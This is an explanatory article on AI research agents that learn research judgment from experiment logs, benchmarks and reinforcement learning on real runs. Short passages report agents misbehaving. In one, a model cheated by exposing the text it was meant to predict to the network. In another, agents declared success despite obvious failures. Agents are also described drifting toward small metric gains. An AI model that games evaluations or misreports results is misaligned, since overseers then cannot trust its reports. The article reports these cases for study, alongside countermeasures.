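# AI research agents learning judgment from their own experiments

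## Research judgment and the experiment record

An AI research agent is a program that uses a language model to do experimental work, most often on machine learning itself. It proposes a change to some system, writes the code, runs the experiment and decides from the result what to try next. Testing a proposal takes far more time and computing than generating one, so the agent's progress depends heavily on which proposals it chooses to test. Human researchers get better at this choice through years of trying things, many of which fail. Some AI researchers now suggest that agents could improve in the same way, by keeping a record of all their experiments, including the failures, and learning from it. How much agents can improve this way depends on how quickly useful experience builds up, how much computing it takes, and whether lessons from one problem help with the next.

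### The parts of research judgment

Research judgment is the ability to choose problems and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort, and to draw the right conclusions from the results. Researchers often call it "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares models with human experts, defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

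Research judgment includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and a researcher can do some of these well and others badly. For example, someone can run a clean experiment and read it correctly, but have chosen a question that nobody needed answered. Choosing a problem might mean deciding to work on a model's training data rather than its architecture. Designing an experiment means finding a test whose result would change the next decision and be worth the resources it takes. Interpretation includes telling a real improvement from luck.

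Writing and debugging code is a separate skill, so Jaffe and Sherburn exclude it from their measurement by dividing the work between two models. The model under test only describes experiments in words, while a second model, the same in every run, implements them and reports the results. Their benchmark supplies the problem, so it covers design and interpretation but not the choice of problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) leaves more of the choices to the agent. Each agent reads a recent paper, proposes five experiments that take little compute, estimates the probability that each will pass a threshold the agent has set, and ranks the five. It does all this before any of the experiments run, because the good experiment is easy to spot afterwards.

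A single project's success is weak evidence of judgment, because execution and circumstances also affect the outcome. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) addresses this by comparing branches that start from the same decision and differ only in the direction taken. It measures a model's taste as the share of these decisions where the model picks the branch that later did better.

### Missing from the published text

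A language model gets much of its knowledge of research from text, and text is a poor source for this skill. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, describe two losses. Authors drop failed experiments and rejected hypotheses so that the paper reads as a straight story, which Liu and colleagues call the Storytelling Tax. Authors also give enough detail to convince a reviewer but too little for someone else to rerun the work, the Engineering Tax. For the latter there is a number. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Missing hyperparameters made up about a quarter of the gaps. (A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model.)

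That count concerns recipes, and an agent could rediscover many missing settings by trial. A team's reasons for abandoning one direction and keeping another are harder to recover, because often nobody wrote them down. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), experienced researchers have tacit knowledge of their failed attempts, which they pass on through mentoring and conversation.

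There is some evidence that discarded attempts hold usable information. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed chemical syntheses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recounts that the trials the model selected for making new vanadium selenite compounds did better than those that experienced chemists chose. The result shows that the approach can work, but it covers one narrow family of compounds, so it is little guide to how widely the approach applies. Human laboratories rarely keep such records in reusable form because doing so takes enormous effort. *Symposium* (2026) proposes shared records in which AI scientist agents would publish everything they do, including dead ends, with little extra effort. Whether this kind of experience can take a model further than human text is disputed.

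### The loop of a research agent

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that implements the loop in its simplest form. It has one file that the agent may edit, one metric to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment (Fortune, 2026). Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a larger version in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, and one of their problems is a good example of how a round works.

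The agent has to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes. A language model is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This model has 124 million weights. The agent measures success by validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text kept out of training, where lower is better. Training text is a less reliable test because a network can score well on it partly by memorising it.

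Each round starts with the proposer, the model that suggests experiments, writing 80 ideas in ordinary language. Another component uses a language model to write ten versions of the code for each idea and keeps the first that fits the existing program. A scheduler finds free hardware, and a worker program trains the network. If training succeeds, the worker uploads the validation loss with the idea, the code change and the execution log. The proposer then writes the next batch. At first, half of the new ideas are variations on earlier ones that beat the starting recipe, and half have to be different from earlier ideas. The share of variations grows in later rounds.

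Running the experiment is the expensive step. Models are trained on GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and researchers measure their use in GPU-hours, one chip working for one hour. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of an Nvidia H100, a common chip in this research, at about $3 per GPU-hour. A typical experiment in the paper's nine research settings took 42.3 GPU-hours, or about $127. A thousand such experiments would cost about $127,000, even though the models in these settings are small.

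### One experiment record

An experiment record is a stored entry of what the agent tried, in what setting, and what it measured. Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 of them. Their format has four blocks: the environment (model, data, budget, reference recipe and scoring rule), the intervention (the exact change to code or settings), the outcome, and metadata such as whether the run finished. One of their cases, in a setting based on Karpathy's small language model Nanochat, looks like this when set out as a record:

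| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Nanochat variant with about 149 million weights; the reference recipe already uses the Muon optimizer |
| Change | A variant of Muon |
| Expectation | Gain of +0.018, judging by similar changes in other settings |
| Measured gain | −0.036 bits per byte, so the change made the model worse |
| Noise | Standard deviation of 0.0057 across three runs of the reference recipe |
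| Failure note | Similar changes mostly helped elsewhere, but this reference already had Muon |

An optimizer is the procedure that turns prediction errors into weight updates. Bits per byte is a close relative of validation loss: it expresses the model's prediction error per byte of text, and again lower is better. The gain is therefore the reference score minus the new score,

$$g = \text{BPB}_{\text{reference}} - \text{BPB}_{\text{candidate}},$$

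and a positive gain is an improvement.

The record includes a noise entry because two runs of an identical recipe end at slightly different scores when their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, differ. A drop in score of 0.036 is about six times the standard deviation in this setting, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A gain of 0.004 from one run would have been very little evidence of an improvement.

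The expectation and the failure note are additions to Wang and colleagues' format. In *Beyond Final Scores*, an evaluation of seven models on long research tasks, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents keep a journal with the hypothesis and the next decision beside each result. Liu and colleagues propose special entries for dead ends that store the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. In the Nanochat case, the setting is the most important field, because "Muon helps" would have been a false lesson if stored without it. A simple statistical method that looked up similar past experiments wrongly forecast +0.018. A language model given no past records, only a description of the setting and the change, predicted −0.035, which was almost exactly right.

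### Four places to keep experience

The simplest place to keep lessons from experiments is a log or a set of notes outside the model. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents write "insight cards", each with a claim, the evidence for it, its scope, a recommended action and the conditions under which it fails. People can read and correct such notes, and another model can use them, but they have no effect until an agent reads them.

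Earlier ideas that a model reads become part of its context, the text available to it while it produces an answer. Language models can learn a pattern from examples in the context and apply it at once, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. It is quick, but context has a limited size. Si and colleagues fill it with a random sample of earlier ideas until no more fit.

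Experience can also go into the weights. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and has its weights adjusted so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In Si and colleagues' language-model problem the action is a research idea and the reward is one divided by the validation loss, so a lower loss earns more. Since the number comes from actually running the experiment, it is a real-execution reward. The rule by which an agent turns what it observes into what it does is its policy. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write it as

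$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ what the agent observes, $m_t$ what it retrieves from memory, and $Q$ the task. Better notes change $m_t$. Training changes $\pi$ itself, and the agent then acts differently even with an empty notebook. The price is legibility: *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that experience in weights is generally harder to inspect, edit or trace to a particular observation, and that repeated updates can cause forgetting.

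The fourth place is a separate predictor, or research world model, which estimates the result of an experiment without running it. In Wang and colleagues' notation,

$$\hat g = M(E, a, H),$$

where $\hat g$ is the predicted gain, $E$ the setting, $a$ the proposed change and $H$ the history of past records. The proposer can stay exactly as it was, and the predictor sorts its ideas so that only the most promising ones get GPU time. In practice these places overlap. Wang and colleagues' predictor is an ordinary language model that reads the log through its context. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a similar predictor and runs a few of its top-rated proposals for real, adding the outcomes to the records.

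For choosing experiments, a predictor mainly has to get the order right. Spearman rank correlation measures this. It compares two rankings of the same items and runs from +1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. With $n$ items, no ties, and $d_i$ as the gap between the two ranks of item $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If a predictor ranks four experiments correctly except that it swaps the top two, $\rho$ is 0.8.

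### Three things an agent can learn from one tuning job

Li and colleagues print the notes that one agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote after such a job. The agent had to pick up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) to make a model with 3 billion weights better at following precise instructions. It could not change the training recipe.

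The agent ran 15 rounds. In the second, the fine-tuned model scored 0.52 on a quick test of 50 prompts, against 0.48 for the original model. That difference amounts to two prompts and is smaller than the test's standard error of about 0.07. The agent took it for progress and spent six more rounds trying to repeat or beat the score. It then ran the full test of 541 prompts and found that its fine-tuned models did worse than the original. Its best result only matched the original, and came from training on eight examples in a single weight update.

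The agent learned three kinds of things. The first was an answer, to use eight examples on this problem, which is useful here but almost nowhere else. The second was a within-problem search memory, a list of selection methods that had failed, such as scoring prompts by keywords or balancing the sources. This list saves effort in round 16 of the same job. The third was a set of rules that might hold on other problems, such as measuring the noise of a test before letting it guide the next round, and assuming, until proven otherwise, that fine-tuning will hurt a model that is already strong on the target test. These rules were guesses from a single case when the agent wrote them down, but if they lead to better choices with a different model, the agent has gained cross-problem judgment.

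### Telling judgment from memory

Better scores late in a job cannot settle which of these an agent has, since all of them raise the score. Li and colleagues separate them with two comparisons. In one, they stop a run near its midpoint and continue it in two copies. Both copies keep the current solution, but one loses its context, its notes and even the comments in its code. The difference between their next attempts,

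$$\Delta S_{\text{intra}} = S^{\text{exp}} - S^{\text{no exp}},$$

measures the value of search memory, because both copies already have the answer so far.

The other comparison uses a held-out task, one that played no part in the learning. The agent attempts it once with the lessons from an earlier task and once without, and receives none of the earlier task's files. The transfer gain is

$$\Delta S_{\text{inter}} = S^{(+)} - S^{(0)},$$

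with $S^{(+)}$ the score with lessons. It can be negative, in which case experience from one problem has made performance on another worse (negative transfer). The notes from the fine-tuning job passed this test on one task. On a held-out problem about serving a language model to users, they raised the agent's average score over three runs by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues chose that case as an illustration, and their results across many tasks are more mixed.

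A careful version of the test needs further controls. Qin and colleagues build sequences of tasks that share some structure but differ in their data or target, so that an agent cannot just resubmit its old solution, and they hide the names of well-known datasets. They also give some agents insight cards from an unrelated sequence. If those help as much as the relevant cards, the benefit did not come from the content of the lessons. Speed is another confounder, since an agent that can reuse old code may score higher within a time limit without choosing better experiments. The strongest evidence of judgment is therefore better choices on held-out tasks, as shown by which experiments the agent runs first and how much computing it needs to reach a given score when the same separate model writes the code for every agent.

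## The case for learning from experience, and the objections to it

The idea that research agents should learn from their own experiments is one case of a broader argument about AI. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, made that argument in the April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They know the method well, but they also have a financial interest in it, because each has since founded a company to pursue it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Sutton's followed in July, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

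### Silver and Sutton's argument

A model that imitates people can become competent at many tasks, but Silver and Sutton doubt that imitation alone can make it much better than that. They argue that most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model has already been used or soon will be. The text also doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. So they want agents to produce their own training data by acting and observing the results.

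Most language models at the time worked in short episodes, answering a user's question and carrying little over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want each agent to have a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years, so that it can adapt to the consequences of its earlier choices. A step that looks useless at first can later get credit for what it led to. This would suit research, where a failed experiment may save months by ruling out a bad direction.

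They also want a different kind of reward. In much of the training they criticise, an expert rates a model's suggestion, such as a proposed experiment, before anyone has tried it. The model then cannot learn to prefer an experiment that the expert undervalues. A grounded reward measures what happened, such as the strength of a new material. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than someone who has only read it.

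The main precedent is AlphaZero, a program that Silver helped build at Google DeepMind. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. It then generated about 100 million more by trial and error and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both programs could easily try something and reliably find out whether it worked. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents never progressed from such closed problems to open-ended ones, where the goal is harder to define.

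The argument holds for research agents only if judgment comes from seeing how experiments turn out, agents can run experiments and record the outcomes, they learn the right lessons from those records, and the lessons help on new problems.

### Judgment comes from seeing outcomes

One objection is that a very capable model might not need to learn from its own experiments, because it has read far more than any researcher and could perhaps reason its way to the right experiment. Silver and Sutton reply that a model trained to imitate human reasoning 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newtonian terms, and that people got beyond those terms only by testing their ideas against the world.

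The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut makes a similar argument in more detail. He treats research taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. He argues that a reasoner that thought much faster than any human and knew everything people have written would plan better experiments than we do, but would still have to run them, because nobody has yet observed the facts it needs. A perfect simulator would let it avoid real-world experiments, but it would then be experimenting inside the simulator.

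Sourbut sees three ways for an agent to get better at choosing experiments. It can observe far more of them, learn more from each one than people do, or deliberate for much longer while relying on weak taste. Observing more experiments takes a lot of computing, while learning more from each one mostly takes better algorithms. He expects deliberation to bring sharply diminishing returns until new results come in. Research logs and interviews with scientists could also give an agent a head start, but he thinks this would help only for a while, because taste loses value as a field moves into areas old experience does not cover.

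There is good evidence that people misjudge research ideas when they have only a description. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language models, 19 written by experts and 24 by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers received ideas at random within their preferred topics, could not change the core method, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

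| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, after execution | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but their scores fell significantly more after researchers carried them out. Reviewers had often assumed when reading a proposal that the method would work. With the finished papers, reviewers could check the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Part of the drop might have come from changes to the ideas, since researchers replaced the human evaluation planned in six AI ideas with automatic scoring. But the result held when Si and his co-authors excluded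 those six.

The AI ideas ended up slightly below the human ones, but with so few projects the difference was not statistically significant. All the ideas were about ways of prompting a model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

The study shows that a written proposal is a poor guide to results, even for experts. Nobody in the study trained on the outcomes, so it did not test whether an agent that sees the results would choose better.

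### Agents can run experiments and record the outcomes

AlphaZero had fixed rules and a perfect simulator that cost almost nothing to run, but research usually has neither. The particle physicist Kyle Cranmer raised this problem at a panel with Silver, described in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025). Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and essentially free, but experiments on physical systems take time and money. Another panellist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, gave the example of an agent learning to steer the proton beam at CERN, where one mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning should be used where mistakes are small and an agent can learn from them before it makes big ones.

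Machine-learning research fits that condition better than particle physics does, because its experiments are programs and a bad one usually wastes only computing. But an experiment still costs far more than playing a game. Wang and colleagues give $127 as the cost of a typical experiment in their settings. At that price, 100 million experiments, one for each proof that AlphaProof generated, would cost $12.7 billion. Research agents will have to learn from far fewer experiments or find a cheaper substitute for most of them.

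In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed propose that an agent learn its own model of the world. They argue that the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, so a simulator built by engineers will contain errors that remain until the engineers notice them. An agent that learns its own model can correct it whenever a prediction fails. For a research agent, this would mean learning a model that predicts the results of experiments and correcting it with occasional real ones. How well this works depends on how accurate the predictions are, and the interview offers no measurements of that.

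Some results also take a long time no matter how much money is spent. A researcher may learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months or years to find out whether the problem was worth choosing. Running more copies of an agent would produce more records but wouldn't shorten that wait. Silver and Sutton agree that physical experiments such as drug trials take time, and suggest that the delay may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

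Agents can also record outcomes wrongly. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six language-model agents attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and one recurring problem was that agents declared success despite obvious failures. An agent that relied on a log full of such entries would learn the wrong lessons. A fairly practical answer is to keep the agent from grading or rewriting its own record. The system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which studies robot navigation in simulation, stores each prediction with its outcome on a card that the agent cannot change afterwards.

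### Agents can learn the right lessons

Even an accurate record can mislead an agent that mistakes a lucky run for a real improvement. A more basic problem is that the agent learns to raise whatever score it is given, and a higher score may not matter much. An agent could lower a small model's validation loss with a hundred minor adjustments and never investigate why training sometimes fails. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* reports that automated research agents tend to drift towards small gains on their metric and stop testing the hypotheses behind their experiments.

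Silver and Sutton reply that people could adjust the reward. A user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a combination of measurements, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then says how satisfied they are, and the network changes the combination. A small amount of human feedback could thus guide a large amount of learning from measurements. A laboratory might do the same with validation loss, compute used and its later view of which findings proved useful.

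This makes the reward more flexible, but somebody still has to choose the goal, and feedback on important research may take years to arrive. Silver and Sutton themselves say the agent's goals are not guaranteed to match what people want. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) agrees that powerful future AI will learn by reinforcement, but strongly disputes that they know, even in outline, how to make it follow human wishes. Sutton would give agents more of the choice by having them set their own sub-problems. In July 2026 he presented a design for this but said it cannot be built yet, as Hu Hanyan (2026) reported in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton: AI should evolve on its own like a baby*.

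The argument is therefore stronger for some parts of research judgment than for others. If a laboratory gives an agent a problem and a good metric, the agent can get useful feedback on its experiment designs, but much less on whether the problem was worth solving.

### The lessons help on new problems

AlphaZero provides little evidence about generalisation, because it trained a separate network for each game, so skill at chess did not have to carry over to Go. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, a commentary on the essay, describes generalisation as perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning, especially on problems with no clear right answer.

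Silver and Sutton expect future agents to combine AlphaZero's ability to discover things with the breadth of language models. An agent that knows many fields may more easily see which lessons from one apply to another. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment that shows it for research judgment. Sourbut expects partial transfer. He thinks habits such as looking for surprising results should be useful in most fields, but a sense of what counts as surprising has to come from experience in the field. Human experts who change fields usually need time to acquire that sense.

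### Learning from human choices instead

A cheaper way to teach taste is to use choices that human researchers have already made. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair, matched by field and period, had more citations. Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. The skill partly carried over to other fields, since training the same model only on computer science raised its accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%. They then used a smaller judge of this kind to reward another model for proposing ideas, and three language models preferred those ideas to the untrained model's in 81.5% of comparisons. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, though, and judging ideas without running them proved unreliable in the execution study. Citations also measure only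 whether other researchers notice and build on a paper. They can miss important papers that take years to find readers, and they contain nothing about unpublished failures.

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of those failures from the dated logs of code changes behind 599 machine-learning papers. Gong and colleagues used a language model to extract 13,271 research decisions, of which the researchers later abandoned 11.5%. Another model then predicted a project's next decision from its first one to three, and scored up to 4 points for similarity to what the researchers did. It averaged 1.33 both without help and with lessons drawn from finished papers, and 1.62 with lessons from the decision logs. This supports the view that papers leave out much of what guides research. But when Gong and colleagues used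 the similarity score as a training reward, the model was rewarded for matching the researchers' next decision, whether or not that decision had worked. Such training costs much less than running experiments, but it can pass on human habits, including bad ones. It may be most useful as a starting point, as the human proofs were for AlphaProof.

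## Training experiments rewarded by real runs

The alternative to copying researchers' decisions is to run the experiments the model proposes and reward it for the measured results. This is the most direct way for an agent to learn from its own trials. Several groups have tried it, and their models clearly improved on the problems they trained on. There is less evidence that such models also choose better experiments on other problems.

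### How a result changes the proposer

Si and colleagues train their proposer with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. After the proposer has written a group of ideas and the experiments have run, each idea's reward is its measured score, or zero if the code fails. The training program then compares each reward with the group's average:

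$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of idea $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. The result, $A_i$, is the idea's advantage. Training changes the proposer's weights so that it becomes more likely to write ideas with a positive advantage and less likely to write ideas with a negative one. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

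Suppose a proposer suggests four ways to improve a model that solves maths problems. The reward is the model's accuracy, and the starting recipe scores 0.48.

| Idea | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different learning rate | 0.48 | +0.08 | +0.34 |
| Average the weights from recent steps | 0.52 | +0.12 | +0.51 |
| New training rule | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.85 |
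| More ambitious training rule (the code crashes) | 0.00 | −0.40 | −1.70 |

The average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.235. The new learning rate did no better than the starting recipe, but the proposer will suggest it more often because the crash pulled the average down. The proposer will suggest the ambitious rule much less often, even if the idea was good and only the code was bad.

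When all the ideas in a group score about the same, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences that may only be noise. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division for a related reason: it makes a task's influence on training depend on how hard the task is.

### Two research problems and an automated executor

Si and colleagues worked on two problems. The first is the pre-training problem described earlier, training a small language model in 25 minutes. The second is a post-training problem, which means improving a model that already has its basic training. The agent has to find a better way to teach maths to a model with 1.5 billion weights in a fixed time. The starting recipe reaches 48.0% accuracy on a validation set. It uses GRPO, so the agent is trying to improve the same method that trains it.

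The automated executor, which writes the code and runs the experiments, could implement most ideas. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas, 90% of the pre-training ideas and 84% of the post-training ideas gave a valid result. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, the shares fell to 78% and 42%. The reward therefore depends on both the idea and the model that codes it, so a model trained to propose ideas may learn to avoid good ones that the coding model can't implement.

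Several times during development, a model cheated by giving the network access to the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues protected the executor against this by freezing the evaluation settings and having the network predict one piece of text at a time in the final test.

### Searching without changing the weights

Their first learning method was the loop described earlier, an evolutionary search that does not change the proposer's weights. It ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for post-training and 80 for pre-training.

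| Problem | Starting recipe | Best from search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach a set validation loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training is the best from a Stanford class that was assigned the same problem. For pre-training, it is the top entry in December 2025 on a public leaderboard where specialists had been competing to cut training time. So the search did about as well as the best student but was far behind the specialists. The 69.4% is the highest of 500 validation scores, so the small lead over the student could be luck, but the 21-point gain over the starting recipe is far too large to be explained that way.

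Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the best post-training recipe early. It removed two parts of GRPO that limit or correct each update, then tuned the settings. Claude 4.5 Opus found the best pre-training recipe near the end of its search. That recipe combined changes to the network with tuned settings and a running average of the weights.

There is good evidence that the feedback helped. On the pre-training problem, Si and colleagues compared ideas from three rounds of search by GPT-5 with an equal number that GPT-5 wrote without seeing any results. The two sets started at about the same level, but the search was clearly ahead from the second round on. The gain came from the search's memory of earlier rounds on the same problem. Only Opus kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 soon levelled off.

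### A better average but no better best idea

The second method, reinforcement learning with GRPO, does change the model's weights. The proposer, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, wrote 256 ideas per round for post-training and 128 for pre-training. Each experiment used eight GPUs, and a full round could occupy 1,024 at once. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* trains its proposer mostly on predicted results because real runs need so many GPUs.

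The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the post-training problem, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pre-training problem. But the best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear trend. The best reward matters more for research than the average, because a laboratory only needs to keep the recipe that works.

The rise in average reward is also weaker evidence of good ideas than it looks. Both averages stayed below the starting recipe's reward because failed experiments count as zero. In pre-training, the starting recipe has a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of about 0.307. Even if every idea that ran had only matched that recipe, an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would have raised the average from 0.194 to 0.246.

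The proposer mostly learned to repeat two simple changes. One replaces the network's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside it at a steady scale, with a slightly different kind. The other uses a running average of the weights from recent training steps. These two changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round of pre-training and 119 of the 128 by the end. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse".

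The proposer's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working out an idea, also became much shorter. During the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest traces failed more often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which are harder to implement, so the reward favoured shorter reasoning.

### Why the average favours safe ideas

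This is expected when the reward is for the average result. Suppose a safe idea works 95% of the time and then scores 0.50, while a bold kind of idea works 30% of the time and then scores 0.69. Their average rewards are 0.475 and 0.207, so training favours the safe one. But ten independent attempts at the bold kind would have a 97% chance of at least one success, which would score higher than the safe idea ever does. The problem also gets worse as the safe idea takes up more of the group, because the proposer tries fewer alternatives and so has fewer chances to be rewarded for a better one.

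Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem. They first added ideas from the previous round to the proposer's prompt, which made no significant difference. Then they gave a bonus for longer output. The traces stopped shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise. Finally, they penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. The ideas stayed varied, and the scores rose, though not clearly faster than without the penalty. They stopped all three runs early, so longer ones might have shown some benefit.

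Another approach is to change what training maximises. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use an objective that favours the best results. In the notation of *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the proposer's ideas. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is just the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the best reward. An idea's advantage is now $e^{\beta r_i}$ divided by the group's average of $e^{\beta r}$, minus one. With $\beta = 10$, the four ideas in the table above would get advantages of −0.31, +0.03, +1.28 and −0.99. Nearly all the encouragement goes to the best idea, and the learning rate that gained nothing becomes less likely. The ambitious idea still suffers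 for its crash, so this does not solve the problem of a weak coder.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an open model from OpenAI separately on each problem, at about $500 per problem, and set new records on almost all the problems they tried. Their program for one GPU calculation took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. So reinforcement learning can improve the best result when the objective rewards it. However, their problems are quicker to score than a training run, and they aimed for one excellent solution to each problem rather than skill that carries over to others.

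### A small model that learns against a large one that doesn't

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, compared updating the weights of a small model with prompting a much larger one. They used 12 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. In one, competitors had to predict which written requests for a free pizza would succeed.

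Yang and colleagues trained the small model, a version of Qwen with 3 billion weights, separately on each competition. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each result with a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group average. The large model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working within AIDE, a program that stores earlier solutions in a tree and prompts the model to improve them. Claude started well ahead on many competitions but improved only slightly, while the small model kept getting better. Yang and colleagues report that the small model finished ahead on 8 of the 12 competitions and scored 22% better than Claude on average.

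The comparison has some weaknesses. The small model's reward came from the competition's grader, which also produced the final scores, and its final score was the best of 128 programs. Training took one to three days per competition on eight GPUs. Yang and colleagues chose competitions in which the small model could already produce a valid entry. The results are still fairly good evidence that training a model on its experience with a single problem can improve results more than storing that experience for a fixed model to use. The comparison doesn't test whether a model trained on one competition does better on the next.

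#### Experiments of unequal length

Yang and colleagues also found that quick experiments can have too much influence. Training often runs many experiments at once and learns from whichever finish first. If the model chooses action $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the action takes time $\Delta t_x$, then a training period of length $T$ produces about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

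results from it. A method that takes one second will produce 100 times as many updates as an equally likely method that takes 100 seconds. In the pizza competition, the agent settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower one scored 0.65.

Multiplying each update by the experiment's duration corrects the bias. $\Delta t_x$ then cancels out, so an action's total influence depends only on how often the model chooses it and how well it performs. This improved the best solutions by 3.85% on average. The bias could be more serious for research agents, because an important experiment may take days while a minor adjustment takes minutes.

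#### Partial credit

A program that loads the data, trains a model and saves its answers in the wrong place would normally get the same reward as one that fails on its first line. To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues had a frozen copy of the small model insert messages into each program, marking up to seven stages such as loading the data or training a model. A program that fails gets −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it reaches. A valid entry gets its real score, usually between −1 and 1, so the agent gains far more from producing a valid entry than from reaching more stages.

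Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22% on average. Without it, some training runs never produced a valid entry, which left the agent almost nothing to learn from. But partial credit mainly teaches an agent to write working programs, which is a different skill from choosing what to try.

### Tests on tasks outside the training set

Other researchers have trained models on many tasks and tested them on held-out ones. In *Frontis-MA1*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 5,758 machine-learning tasks, mostly from Kaggle, and removed overlaps with their tests. They first trained a model with 35 billion weights to imitate about 26,000 successful examples, including solutions from stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on its own runs, with an objective that favours the best results, similar to the one Yuksekgonul and colleagues used.

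One test was MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past Kaggle competitions. With the same search program, the share of attempts good enough for a medal rose from 39.39% before training to 60.61% after it. On ten tasks from published scientific papers, the model matched or beat the published result on five before training and seven after. Two extra tasks out of ten is weak evidence, but the Kaggle gain is substantial, and a second base model improved by a similar amount.

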